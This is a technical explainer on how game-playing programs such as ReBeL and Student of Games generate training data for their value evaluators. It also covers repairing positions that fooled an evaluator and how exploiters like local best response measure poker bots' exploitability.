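### ReBeL's training loop

In ReBeL, each search supplies the starting situation for the next one. Brown and colleagues describe the following loop:

1. Start from a public belief state, called the root, and build the next few moves. The first root is the start of the game.
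2. Pick one of the T iterations that CFR is about to run, at random.
3. Run CFR, with the evaluator supplying the leaf values on every iteration. When the chosen iteration arrives, follow the players' current strategies from the root to a leaf, and remember that leaf and its ranges.
4. After the last iteration, store the root in the training data, along with the values that the search computed for each information state there.
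5. Make the remembered leaf the new root, and repeat until the game ends.

Except at the start of the game, every root was a leaf in the previous search, so the evaluator has already given it a value. Solving the root looks further ahead and usually produces a better value, which the evaluator then trains on.

Step 2 matters because CFR uses the evaluator on every iteration, and a single iteration's ranges can be far from the average. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors+ run tabulated earlier, player 1's first four ranges average (0.47, 0.36, 0.17), but the second is (0.20, 0.80, 0). Player 2 sees only that player 1 has chosen, so the search has a single leaf, and the random choice of iteration affects only which range is paired with that leaf.

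If ReBeL always used the average range for the next root, the evaluator would train on (0.47, 0.36, 0.17) and get no correction at (0.20, 0.80, 0), even though CFR used the evaluator's value there to compute the third strategy. If ReBeL instead picks one of four iterations at random, each range has a 25% chance of becoming the next root. In its experiments, ReBeL used a version of CFR that gives later iterations more weight in the average, and the matching version of the loop also picks them more often. With four iterations, the chances would be 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

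The loop trains the evaluator only for the kind of search that produced its data. Brown and colleagues therefore run the same algorithm in matches as in training, but without the random exploration. They warn that the extra constraints used in earlier programs could lead to public belief states that never came up in self-play, and that the networks may be inaccurate on those states.

ReBeL also reduces the variety of ranges that the evaluator has to handle. In plain CFR, a single iteration can produce almost any range at a leaf, even after the average strategy has settled. Brown and colleagues developed CFR-AVG, a variant that instead gives the evaluator the ranges that follow from the average strategy so far. These change slowly and approach equilibrium. In full-size hold'em against BabyTartanian8, an earlier champion program, a ReBeL model trained with plain CFR lost 0.010 big blinds a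 hand, while an otherwise identical model trained with a modified form of CFR-AVG won 0.009.

Narrower inputs probably helped, but they can't explain the whole gain. In a smaller game, the modified form of CFR-AVG also beat the plain method when both had a perfect evaluator, which needs no training data. The original form, which is the one with a proof, did worse than the plain method in that test.

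### Why one player sometimes moves at random

ReBeL sometimes plays random moves in training so that it also visits leaves that are underestimated. Each time it follows a path to a leaf, it selects one of the two players at random. At each of that player's decisions, it has a 25% chance of picking a move uniformly at random instead of using the strategy.

This exploration reaches single unusual moves fairly often but combinations of them rarely. Suppose a player has eight possible moves and the strategy never makes one of them. That player is chosen to explore in half of the searches, and the exploring player moves at random with probability 0.25, so the avoided move comes up with probability ½ × 0.25 × ⅛, or about 1.6%. If a leaf lies behind two such moves by the same player within one search, the probability of reaching it is about 1 in 2,000.

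Only one player explores at a time because CFR ignores leaves that neither player's strategy reaches. Suppose player 1 can check or bet, and player 2 can answer a bet by calling or raising. On some iteration, player 1 never bets and player 2 would never raise. CFR multiplies the value of the leaf after the raise by player 2's probability of raising when it computes what betting is worth to player 1, and by player 1's probability of betting when it computes what raising is worth to player 2. Both probabilities are zero, so the evaluator could return any number for that leaf without changing either strategy.

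If player 2 would raise half the time, the same leaf counts for half of the value of betting. Overestimating the leaf's value could lead CFR to start betting as player 1, even though player 1's current strategy never bets. Random moves by one player are enough to reach this leaf. Brown and colleagues note that training would still be correct if both players explored, but the program would spend time solving leaves whose values don't matter.

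### Stored queries in Student of Games

ReBeL's loop moves forward through the game, so it skips most of the leaves that each search evaluates. Student of Games can return to them. During self-play, it records every query that its searches send to the evaluator and puts a few of them in a queue. Separate processes run a new search from the situation in each queued query and store the resulting values as training targets.

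Each of these new searches also queries the evaluator at its own leaves. The program adds each of those queries to the queue with a small probability, typically 0.1 or 0.2, so that they don't crowd out queries from the games themselves. Schmid and colleagues call the added queries recursive queries. They are meant to help the evaluator learn reasonable values for all the leaves of a search, including those far from the moves the players made.

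The settings for each game determine how many situations the program solves. If each solved situation adds an average of r new ones to the queue, each query from a game leads to 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r), solved situations.

| Game | Average number of queries kept per search in a game | Average number kept per solved query (r) | Solved situations per search in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
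| Scotland Yard | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Chess | 1 | 0.2 | 1.25 |

Recursive queries therefore make up about 10% of the solved situations in poker and Scotland Yard, and 20% in chess. If r were 1 or more, the program would add queries to the queue faster than it could solve them.

The program keeps only a tiny fraction of its queries. In poker, each search updates its strategies 1,000 times and queries the evaluator for every leaf on each update. Even a search with a single leaf therefore makes 1,000 queries, and the program keeps fewer than one of them on average.

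Student of Games relies less on random moves than ReBeL does. When its search tree grows in a game with hidden information, it adds the situations that follow every possible move, including moves its strategy avoids. Those situations become leaves, so queries about them can enter the queue even if nobody plays those moves. This may be why the program could train on Scotland Yard without random moves. In poker it plays a random move 10% of the time, and unlike ReBeL it does so for both players.

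Neither program's training procedure compares the evaluator's old value with the newly solved one to decide whether to store a situation. ReBeL keeps the latest 12 million examples and trains on a uniform sample of them. Student of Games also trains on a moving window of recent data. An example the evaluator got badly wrong gets no priority and leaves the data as soon as any other of the same age.

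Checking the error before storing an example would save little, because the program can measure the error only after solving the situation, which takes most of the computation. Brown and colleagues found that generating data was their bottleneck, and used 90 machines with eight graphics cards each to do it for full-size hold'em. Once training begins, a step changes the network more when its output is further from the target, up to a limit, and hardly at all when the output is already right. The measured error could also help decide which examples to keep longer or train on more often, but neither program uses it that way.

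### Does search steer training towards errors?

Even without any check, self-play could work like an attack on the evaluator, because a search prefers options that the evaluator overrates. Suppose player 1 chooses between two leaves. Leaf A is worth 0, and the evaluator rates it correctly. Leaf B is worth −0.05, but the evaluator rates it at +0.05. After one iteration, CFR puts all of player 1's probability on B. In ReBeL, the path to the next root then ends at B about 94% of the time, and a random move leads to A about 6% of the time. The program soon solves B, the evaluator learns a lower value for B, and the search switches to A.

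If the error is reversed, so that B is worth +0.05 but the evaluator rates it at −0.05, CFR favours A and the path reaches B only 6% of the time. ReBeL therefore samples B 15 times as often when it is overrated as when it is underrated. An underestimate for player 1 is an overestimate for player 2, so the search would also find this error quickly if player 2 could steer towards B, but only player 1 has a choice in this example.

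The steering effect is therefore real, but it finds errors only as a by-product of sending the search to options with high estimates, whether those estimates are right or wrong. If B were truly worth +0.05 and the evaluator rated it correctly, the path would still end there 94% of the time. As the evaluator improves, a growing share of the frequently visited leaves should be ones it already values accurately. Self-play searches for the move with the highest estimated winnings, whereas someone attacking an image classifier searches for the picture that causes the largest error. The two searches coincide only when an overestimate decides which move looks best.

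The unusual ranges in the data don't depend on evaluator errors either. The ranges (0.20, 0.80, 0) and (0.87, 0.13, 0) in Rock-Paper-Scissors+ came from a search with a perfect evaluator, and arose because CFR reacts strongly to its first few results. ReBeL would therefore collect them even if its evaluator had no errors left to correct. Here self-play, like DeepStack's random ranges, serves to cover the inputs that CFR produces. The proof that ReBeL's training converges also depends on visiting every relevant leaf repeatedly, and doesn't require self-play to favor positions the evaluator gets wrong.

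Some errors are hard for self-play to find because both players use the same evaluator. If the evaluator underrates an attack by player 2, player 1 gets little practice defending against it. Random moves may start the attack, but the strategy chooses most later moves and may not continue the attack properly. An opponent trained separately to beat the program may not share the mistake.

Researchers could measure the steering effect directly by recording the evaluator's value at every leaf of a search, solving a random sample of those leaves, and checking whether the errors are larger at leaves where the search placed more probability. Brown et al. and Schmid et al. instead report exploitability and match results, which measure how well the whole system works.

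### What the experiments compare

An experiment to isolate the effect of training on positions that fooled the evaluator would need two programs with the same network, solver and number of solved situations. One would train on the leaves with the largest errors, and the other on random leaves from the same searches. The published experiments instead either compare whole sources of data or follow one program as it trains.

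The most direct comparison of data sources is the ReBeL experiment described earlier, in which self-play succeeded and random public belief states failed. The self-play network performed about as well as 125 CFR iterations, and Brown and colleagues note that top poker programs typically use 100 to 1,000. The test game was turn endgame hold'em, in which both players automatically check or call through the first two betting rounds, so decisions begin after the turn card. Even so, the game has about 2 × 10^11 information states. Brown and colleagues calculated exploitability for only one set of four public cards and one stack size, although the network had trained on many.

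The random data in this experiment was simpler than DeepStack's, because Brown and colleagues drew the situations uniformly and did not sort hands into groups of similar strength. If they also drew the ranges uniformly, the training data would have contained almost no ranges dominated by strong or weak hands, which could account for much of the failure. The experiment shows that self-play is far better than naive random data, but not that it is better than a carefully designed generator, which DeepStack's results suggest can work well.

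ReBeL also learned Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in secret and take turns making higher bids about how many dice show a certain face, until someone challenges the last bid. Brown and colleagues compared ReBeL, searching two moves ahead, with CFR and fictitious play, which solve the whole game. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly makes the best reply to the other's average strategy. All the methods ran for 1,024 iterations.

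| Dice per player | Exploitability, CFR on the whole game | ReBeL with CFR | Fictitious play on the whole game | ReBeL with fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with five faces | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| One, with six faces | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| Two, with three faces | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.057 | 0.020 |

ReBeL was roughly 8 to 15 times as exploitable as the full solution with CFR, but with fictitious play it did about as well as the full solution in one version and better in the other two, so the gap depends heavily on the solver. Other factors besides the evaluator's error also affect the gap. Brown and colleagues estimated ReBeL's strategy by averaging 1,024 playthroughs, which makes its exploitability figures upper bounds, and the searches stop before they reach an exact equilibrium. The results show that self-play can train an evaluator well enough for play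 close to equilibrium, but they include no comparison with an evaluator trained on different data.

Student of Games becomes less exploitable as it trains, both in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, and on the small Scotland Yard map. These results show that the whole method improves with training, but not how much self-play games, stored queries and recursive queries each contribute.

Schmid and colleagues also trained three standard reinforcement-learning methods on Leduc poker, without search. The best policy-gradient agent, which adjusts its strategy directly, could still be exploited for 0.078 chips a hand. A deep Q-network, which learns a value for each action, could be exploited for about 0.9. Q-learning with a table instead of a network could be exploited for about 1.3, which is more than the one-chip ante a player would lose by folding every hand. Leduc poker is small, so the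 agents probably met every situation many times. Their failure suggests that visiting the right positions is not enough if the method learns the wrong values there, or can't represent a strategy that chooses between moves at random.

Schmid and colleagues compared training with and without recursive queries only in Go, where nothing is hidden. They held a tournament for each version against the same types of opponent, which were AlphaZero (DeepMind's program for chess and Go) and two older Go programs, Pachi and GnuGo. They calculated Elo ratings with GnuGo fixed at zero. A gap of 400 Elo points means the stronger player should score about 91% of the points.

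| Program | Rating without recursive queries | Rating with recursive queries |
|---|---|---|
| Student of Games, 800 simulations | 1,426 | 1,579 |
| Student of Games, 16,000 simulations | 1,970 | 2,025 |
| AlphaZero, 16,000 simulations | 3,139 | 3,431 |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | 869 | 958 |

Student of Games has higher ratings with recursive queries, but so do AlphaZero and Pachi, whose training had nothing to do with the change. At 16,000 simulations, Student of Games trails AlphaZero by 1,406 points with recursive queries, up from 1,169 without them, and its lead over Pachi shrinks slightly. The ratings therefore don't clearly show that recursive queries helped. The queries could matter more in poker or Scotland Yard, where the evaluator has to handle many ranges for the same public situation.

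Match results don't show which data source is best, because the programs differ in their networks, bet sizes and search as well as their training data. Against Slumbot, Student of Games won 0.007 big blinds a hand, ReBeL won 0.045, and Supremus, which is based on DeepStack, won 0.176.

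## How is a position that fooled the evaluator added to its training?

Self-play collects fooled positions only as a by-product. When an opponent has already won by exploiting a position, the program's trainers know that something is wrong there and can add it on purpose. A full repair has six steps:

1. Record the position and the values the evaluator gave it.
2. Rebuild both players' ranges, unless the program saved them.
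3. Compute corrected values for the position with those ranges.
4. Mix the corrected example with ordinary training data.
5. Retrain the evaluator.
6. Attack the program again, because its new strategy may have new weaknesses.

None of the hidden-information programs described so far runs all six steps. Student of Games comes closest, because it solves some of its stored queries again.

### Recording the position and its ranges

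The position to record often comes before the one where the loss becomes obvious. Suppose a poker program enters a large pot because its evaluator overrated a leaf in the search, then plays every later decision correctly and still loses. Trainers can find the faulty leaf by going back through the program's searches, solving the leaf that each one led towards, and comparing the result with the evaluator's estimate.

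The evaluator takes both players' ranges as input, so the training record of a position that fooled it must include them. In no-limit Texas hold'em, the ranges make up most of the input, which has more than 2,000 numbers according to Brown and colleagues. The simplest method is to save the ranges when the search runs. However, the record of a match usually contains only the cards and the moves, and in that case the trainers have to reconstruct the ranges.

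Kubíček and colleagues compute a player's range in programs with a policy network, which gives the probability of each move in each information state. For each private holding that fits the public record, their method multiplies the probabilities that a player with that holding would have made the recorded moves. Suppose a player was equally likely to start with a strong or a weak hand and has bet twice. If the network bets strong hands with probabilities 0.9 and then 0.8, and weak hands with 0.3 and then 0.5, the products are 0.72 and 0.15. Dividing each by their sum gives a range of 83% strong and 17% weak.

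This method needs a list of all the hidden situations that fit the public record. In Goofspiel and Battleships, a constraint solver can generate the list, but the list may be far too long to use. On a five-by-five Battleships board, more than 10^8 ship placements are possible after the first move. In their matches, Kubíček and colleagues searched only parts of the game with fewer than 25,000 or 100,000 possible histories, depending on the test.

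Reconstruction is less reliable for programs that search during play. Schmid and colleagues point out that the strategy a search produces can depend on time limits, random choices and earlier searches, so running it again may not give the same ranges.

The trainers must also choose a range for the opponent, because the attacker may play very differently from the opponent the program simulated. The training example should use the simulated opponent's range, because that is the range for which the evaluator gave its wrong answer. Values for the attacker's real range would also be correct, but they would train the evaluator on an input that this search never used.

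### Labels from game results and labels from searches

The corrected values serve as the example's label and are commonly obtained in one of two ways. An outcome label is the final result of a game that passed through the position. A bootstrapped label comes from a new search that uses the evaluator itself at its leaves. ReBeL trains on bootstrapped labels. Student of Games uses outcomes for some positions from its self-play games and bootstrapped labels for the queries in its queue.

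An outcome label doesn't depend on the evaluator's estimate of any later position, but it is very noisy. In a game that ends in +1 or −1, a single result from an even position is always off by 1. The average of n results has a typical error of about 1/√n, so reducing the error to 0.05 takes 400 games. A fresh search that gives a label off by 0.1 is about as accurate as the average of 100 games.

A game also gives a result only for the private information each player actually had. After the turn card in Texas hold'em, that is one of 1,128 possible hands for each player, while a search produces values for all of them.

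Brown and colleagues describe the choice of label for ReBeL as a trade-off between bias and variance. They note that outcome labels are unbiased only if the players do not leave their strategies to explore. Otherwise, a random blunder later in the game would count against the position.

Choosing games by their result also creates a bias. If trainers save only games that the program lost, every outcome label is a loss, even for positions worth zero. They can avoid this by playing new games from the position, but the results still measure only how well the current players do. If the program regularly misplays a sound position, outcome labels will make the position look bad.

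### Correcting errors from the end of the game backwards

A bootstrapped label can repeat the error it is meant to correct. Suppose an attack leads through positions A, B and C, after which the game ends and the program loses a point. Each position is worth −1 to the program, but the evaluator rates each at 0. In each round, the trainers search one move ahead from all three positions and retrain the evaluator on the results.

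| After round | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the first round, only the search from C reaches the end of the game. The search from A gets its value from the evaluator's rating of B, which is still 0. A's new label therefore matches the old estimate, and the trainers might conclude that the evaluator rated A correctly. An outcome label or a search three moves deep would have corrected A's rating immediately.

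The repair can also fail if the trainers save A but leave out B and C, because A's label then still relies on an uncorrected rating of B. Student of Games addresses this with recursive queries, in which solving A can add B to the queue. With the poker setting, however, B would enter the queue only about once every ten times the program solved A, even if B were A's only leaf.

The proofs for both ReBeL and Student of Games rely on this backward correction. For Student of Games, Schmid and colleagues imagine an evaluator that memorises every value it receives. The values of positions one move from the end converge to exact values as the number of CFR iterations grows. Positions before them can then use those values, and the corrections spread back to the start of the game. Such an evaluator would need an exponentially large memory.

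For ReBeL, Brown and colleagues consider an evaluator that returns the latest value computed for a position, or 0 if there is none. They prove that training reduces its error to at most C/√T on every public belief state that could come up in play, where T is the number of CFR iterations per search and C depends on the game. The initial errors therefore disappear, and the only error left comes from stopping each search early.

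Training a neural network on C also changes its ratings of similar positions, because the network doesn't store a separate value for each position. If it treats A and B as similar to C, the correction may reach them sooner than in the table. The correction may also lower a rating that was already correct.

### Different values that are both correct

A fresh search and the evaluator may also return different values when both are correct. At the equilibrium range in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, for example, (0, 0, 0) and (0, +1, −2) are both correct lists of values for Rock, Paper and Scissors. If the evaluator returns one list and the search returns the other, they differ by 2 points on Scissors, the most a player can win in this game. Trainers who collected the positions with the largest differences would add this one to the repair set unnecessarily.

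Training on both lists does no harm, because any average of correct lists is also correct. The midpoint of the two lists is (0, +0.5, −1). Weighted by the range, it gives the correct value, 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. Brown and colleagues use this property to justify training ReBeL on values from many searches that may have found different equilibria.

Combining values from different lists can give a wrong estimate. For example, (0, +1, 0) overrates the situation by 0.4 points. Outcome labels could produce such a combination because each game gives a result for only one holding. The results for Paper might come from a stage of training when player 2 always replied with Rock, and those for Scissors from a stage when player 2 used the equilibrium mix.

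### Mixing corrected and ordinary examples

A network that trains only on corrected examples can fit them in ways that make its other ratings worse. Suppose it rates pure Paper at +1 in Rock-Paper-Scissors+, and the trainers give it the correct value of −2. It could fit this example by lowering all its ratings by 3 points, but it would then rate the equilibrium as a loss of 3 points a game. Adding ordinary examples with correct values prevents this, because a network that lowered all its ratings would fit those examples poorly.

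If the trainers add too few corrected examples, the repair may have little effect. In ReBeL's store of 12 million examples, 1,000 corrected ones would make up about one in 12,000. The trainers could include each corrected example many times. If the evaluator takes ranges as input, this doesn't change the correct answer, because each copy includes the ranges that the answer depends on. It only gives that position more weight in training and other positions less.

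### Why saving the cards is not enough

Repetition has a different effect when the program learns by playing from saved deals. Suppose a poker program faces a final bet, and calling wins 3 chips if the opponent is bluffing and loses 1 otherwise. The opponent bluffs 30% of the time, so calling gains 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2 chips on average. Suppose also that the trainers save only deals in which the program called and lost. The opponent has a strong hand in all of these deals, so calling always loses a chip. A program that practises on them learns to fold, and a real opponent can then bluff with every weak hand.

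The problem remains even if the opponent's cards are hidden during the practice games. Over many games, the program still learns how often calling wins, and that frequency depends on the saved deals. Restarting repeatedly from a single deal is the extreme case, because the opponent has the same hand every time.

*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in programs that learn a strategy directly through self-play, without search. Its method, Data-Augmented Game Starts (DAGS), begins some training games from states saved in earlier games, to speed up learning in long games, where self-play rarely reaches the important decisions. Trainers who restarted games from fooled positions would face the same problem with beliefs.

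A saved state in DAGS is a complete copy of the game, including all the hidden information and the simulator's internal variables. When a game starts from a saved state, each player still sees only their own observations. The setting β determines the share of training games that start this way, and the program picks the saved state for each one uniformly at random. The other games start normally.

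Lanier and colleagues construct a small game to show how this can change the equilibrium. Player 1 secretly chooses A or B, and player 2 then chooses A or B. The payoffs to player 1 are:

| Player 1 | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −10 |

In equilibrium, both players choose A with probability 11/13, or about 85%, and player 1 loses an average of 9/13 of a point. Now suppose the saved states come from games between players who chose at random. Half of these states are the start of the game, a quarter are player 2's decision after A, and a quarter are player 2's decision after B.

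If every training game begins from a saved state (β = 1), player 2 faces B at least a quarter of the time, even if player 1 always chooses A when given the chance. Player 2 does best by choosing B whenever player 1's B comes up more than 2/13 of the time, or about 15%. Player 2 therefore learns to always choose B, and player 1 learns to always choose A. In a normal game, player 2 then loses a point every time instead of winning 9/13 of a point.

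A smaller β reduces the distortion without removing it. With β = 0.5, player 1 has to choose A about 96% of the time to make up for the extra Bs in the restarted games. Lanier and colleagues prove that the original equilibrium of this game fails for any β above zero.

Lanier and colleagues' remedy is to add a flag to every observation that tells both players how the game began, with 0 for a normal start and 1 for a saved state. The players can then use different strategies in the two cases, and only the strategy for flag 0 matters in real play. Lanier and colleagues prove that if the players reach an equilibrium of the combined training game, their strategies for flag 0 are an equilibrium of the original game.

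The theorem shows that the restarts do no harm at that equilibrium, but not that they help. In the proof, the strategies for the two flags are separate. Any benefit comes from using one neural network for both, so that what it learns in restarted games carries over to normal ones. With β = 1 there are no normal games, so the network never trains on flag 0 and the remedy can't work.

### What Data-Augmented Game Starts measured

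Lanier and colleagues tested DAGS on three-card Kuhn poker, four-card Goofspiel, and the game they constructed. To make exploration difficult, they turned every decision into a walk across a grid. The square for each action is 10 or 20 steps away, depending on the version, and a player who doesn't reach the chosen square in that many steps forfeits. Each step has five options, at most two of which bring the player closer to a given square, so random steps reach it less than once in 90 million attempts in the 20-step version.

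The saved states came from 1,000 games played by a program that picked its actions at random but always walked correctly. The walks don't affect the strategy of the underlying game, so Lanier and colleagues could still calculate exploitability exactly. Each training run lasted 16 million steps.

Without the walks, all values of β gave similarly low exploitability in Kuhn poker and Goofspiel. With 10-step walks in Goofspiel, ordinary self-play stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, while DAGS reached much lower values. With 20-step walks, ordinary self-play learned nothing useful and stayed at about 6, while DAGS kept improving. In Goofspiel, β = 1 did better than β = 0.5, probably because most games from a normal start ended in forfeits and the program learned little from them.

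The constructed game reversed that result. With β = 1, exploitability stayed above 0.7 even without walks. With β = 0.5 and the flag, the program did well both with and without walks. Kuhn poker and Goofspiel showed little sign of the distortion, so restarting from saved states doesn't always bias the strategy noticeably. But the saved games covered random choices by both sides. States from a successful attack would be a much narrower sample and might distort beliefs more.

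### Adding the opponent's reply to the search

The repairs so far change the evaluator's values for particular positions. Brown and colleagues introduced a different kind of repair in 2018, for searches that let the opponent choose among several continuations at each leaf. Instead of correcting a position, their self-generative method adds the strategy that exploited it to the list of continuations:

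1. Compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and put the opponent's part of it on the list.
2. Solve the depth-limited game, with the opponent choosing from the list at each leaf.
3. Find an approximate best response to the solution, assuming that the player follows the blueprint after the leaves.
4. Add this response to the list and return to step 2, until the list is long enough.

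Step 3 takes relatively little computation because the player's strategy is fixed, so finding a response involves only one decision-maker. Brown and colleagues estimate that computing an equilibrium in a large game takes about 1,000 times as much computation as finding a best response. The method resembles an older algorithm called double oracle, which also builds a list of strategies by adding best responses.

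In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, suppose the list starts with only the reply Rock. If Player 1 plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities (r, p, s), the estimated value is p − 2s, so the search picks pure Paper, with an estimate of 1. The best response is Scissors, which makes the true value −2. After Scissors is added to the list, the estimate becomes the smaller of p − 2s and 2r − 2p. The search then picks (0.6, 0.4, 0), with an estimate of 0.4, but the best response is Paper, which makes the true value −0.6. Once Paper is added, the list contains all three replies.

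| Replies on the list | Mix the search picks | Estimated value | True value | Share of all mixes rated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | −2 | 48% |
| Rock, Scissors | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.4 | −0.6 | 80% |
| Rock, Scissors, Paper | (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last column gives the share of the triangle of possible mixes for which each reply is best. Scissors is the best reply to 32% of the mixes, so adding it corrects the ratings of all of those, although the search had found only one of them.

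A good first entry doesn't necessarily shorten the process. If the list starts with player 2's equilibrium mix, every option looks worth 0, and the search might pick Rock. Adding the reply Paper could then lead it to pick Paper, and adding the reply Scissors could lead it to pick Scissors. All three estimates would be 0, the correct value of the game, but each choice would lose to its best response. The method would need three additions instead of two.

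### How far one correction reaches

Now suppose the trainers keep only the reply Rock and correct the evaluator's rating of pure Paper from 1 to −2. The search then moves to a nearby mix, (0.01, 0.99, 0), which the evaluator still rates at 0.99, although its true value is −1.96. The correction has reduced the loss by 0.04 points a game.

The trainers could keep correcting mixes one at a time. If the search considers only probabilities in steps of 0.01, there are 5,151 mixes, and the evaluator rates 1,717 of them above 0. The trainers would have to correct all 1,717 before the equilibrium could share the top rating. With steps of 0.001, they would have to correct 167,167. Adding the missing replies instead takes two corrections at either step size.

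A neural network wouldn't need that many corrections, because training it on one mix also changes its ratings of similar mixes. But one total value doesn't show how much the correction should change with distance from that mix. The evaluator overrates pure Paper by 3 points, (0.4, 0.6, 0) by 1 point, and the equilibrium not at all. If the network's ratings change too little around pure Paper, the search can move to a neighbouring mix, and if they change too much, the network may underrate the equilibrium.

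The labels in ReBeL and Student of Games give a value for each information state, not just one total. For pure Paper, the correct values of Rock, Paper and Scissors are +2, −2 and 0. Applying these values at (0.01, 0.99, 0) gives 0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.96, which is correct. One label is therefore enough to calculate the correct total for every mix where Scissors is the best reply. The network still has to learn to reuse the values for all those mixes, and no single training example requires this.

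In this game, an added reply also can never push a rating below the true value, since player 2 could choose that reply. In larger games this holds only if the player's blueprint is good enough. Otherwise, a generated response may win by exploiting mistakes that the blueprint makes after the leaf, although the real program would search again there and might avoid them. The search would then play too cautiously. Brown and colleagues correct for this by reducing the response's values until it does no better against the blueprint than the opponent's own blueprint strategy does.

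### Results in poker

Brown and colleagues first tested the method in a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round, which is small enough to compute exploitability exactly. One player bets three quarters of the pot, but the other player's precomputed strategy covers only bets of half the pot and the full pot. With one continuation per leaf, searching for a response was worse than treating the bet as one of the two familiar sizes. Searching did significantly better with more continuations, and with 16 it was nearly as good as having included the bet in the precomputed strategy from the beginning. Solving to the end of the game would have required a search about 10,000 times as large.

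Brown and colleagues then built Modicum, the poker program that ran on a four-core processor. It used ten continuations from the self-generative method at the end of the first betting round. For the second round, they made four by hand: the blueprint and versions of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. The results below are in big blinds per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of the program | Against BabyTartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
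|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | −0.057 ± 0.013 | −0.011 ± 0.008 |
| Search with one value per leaf | −0.010 ± 0.008 | −0.001 ± 0.015 |
| Search with several values per leaf | +0.006 ± 0.005 | +0.011 ± 0.009 |

Adding continuations clearly helped against BabyTartanian8. Against Slumbot, the intervals for the two searches overlap, so the improvement is less certain. The full program used both generated and handmade responses, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

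Even with better continuations, the estimates of what each one is worth can still be wrong. Modicum estimated its second-round values by playing out sample games. When Brown and colleagues replaced the sample games with a small neural network, trained on 180 million examples per player, the program lost to BabyTartanian8 by 0.011 ± 0.010 big blinds a hand. They kept the network small so it would run quickly on the same processor.

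The method also needs a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium, and its search time grows in proportion to the number of continuations. An evaluator that takes ranges as input has neither limitation, but training it takes much more computation. Brown and colleagues give figures of over a million processor-core hours for DeepStack and under 1,000 for Modicum.

Kubíček and colleagues propose a way to combine the two kinds of repair. Their network estimates the value of each complete hidden situation against several opponent strategies. For any pair of ranges, a program can average these values and let the opponent pick its best strategy, which gives a training label without a new search. One stored strategy could then supply labels for many ranges, including those around a position that fooled the evaluator. The labels would still be wrong wherever the stored strategies don't include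 the opponent's best reply or the player's own blueprint is weak.

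## What do purpose-built exploiters find that self-play misses?

In self-play, both sides try to play well by the program's own estimates. An exploiter is an agent built only to beat one opponent, so it can make moves that would lose to anyone else.

Suppose player 2 can open with an odd move that loses a point against the right reply and wins a point against the wrong one. The program's evaluator correctly rates the position after the opening at −1 for player 2. But it rates the position after the wrong reply at +1.5 for player 1, when the true value is −1, so the program would choose that reply. In self-play, player 2 uses the same evaluator, so it avoids the opening. An exploiter that tries the opening against the program wins a point each time and learns to repeat it.

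Random moves in self-play can also lead to the opening, but they rarely produce an attack that takes several odd moves in a row. An exploiter can practise such an attack in every game. Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Exploitability*, describe this as a shift in the data. A self-play agent is trained on one distribution of play, and another player can leave it with legal moves, either on purpose or by playing badly.

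### Why exact best responses are out of reach

The strongest possible exploiter is the best response. Finding it takes far less computation than finding an equilibrium, but it still requires the target's move probabilities at every decision point the response might lead to. Researchers have been able to calculate best responses since 2011 in limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and about 10^14 decision points. The no-limit game has more than 10^160 decision points.

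An exact calculation is also harder when a program searches during play. The program has no strategy for a situation until it runs a search there, so the calculation would require a separate search for every public situation in the game.

Researchers use exploiters that only approximate the best response, so the exploiters' winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. If an exploiter wins nothing, the target may be sound or the exploiter may be too weak.

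### Local best response

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), a poker exploiter that needs little compute. At the start of a hand, LBR treats all private hands that its own cards don't rule out as equally likely. Each time the target acts, LBR updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which requires access to the target's strategy. This gives the target's exact range, without grouping similar hands.

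LBR then looks one decision ahead. For each bet it considers, it calculates how often the target would fold at once and which hands would remain otherwise. It assumes that nobody bets again after that. The value of a bet is

F × pot + (1 − F) × [W × (pot + b) − (1 − W) × (c + b)],

where F is the probability that the target folds, W is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold, c is the amount LBR must pay to call, and b is the amount it adds on top. LBR picks the action with the highest value, and folds if no action has a positive one.

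As an invented example, let the pot be 10 chips with nothing to call. The target has a weak hand 60% of the time and a strong one 40% of the time, and LBR's hand beats only the weak ones. Checking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 chips. The value of betting 10 chips depends on how the target replies:

| Target's reply to the bet | F | W | Value of betting | LBR's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never folds | 0 | 60% | 8 | bet |
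| Folds half of its weak hands | 30% | 43% | 5 | check |
| Folds half of all its hands | 50% | 60% | 9 | bet |

The second target folds only losing hands, and LBR does not exploit it. LBR exploits the mistakes of the other two with the same bet.

LBR is greedy because it looks only one decision ahead. Against an opponent who always calls, the best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything with any hand that is more likely than not to win. With 200 big blinds each, this wins about 50 big blinds a hand. LBR bets everything as soon as it is ahead and wins 34. When Lisý and Bowling made LBR call through the first two betting rounds, it won 49.

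They then tested LBR on leading programs from the annual computer poker competition. The table gives LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb.

| Actions open to LBR | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in all rounds | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes in all rounds | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Call in the first two rounds, then also fold, bet the pot or go all in | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
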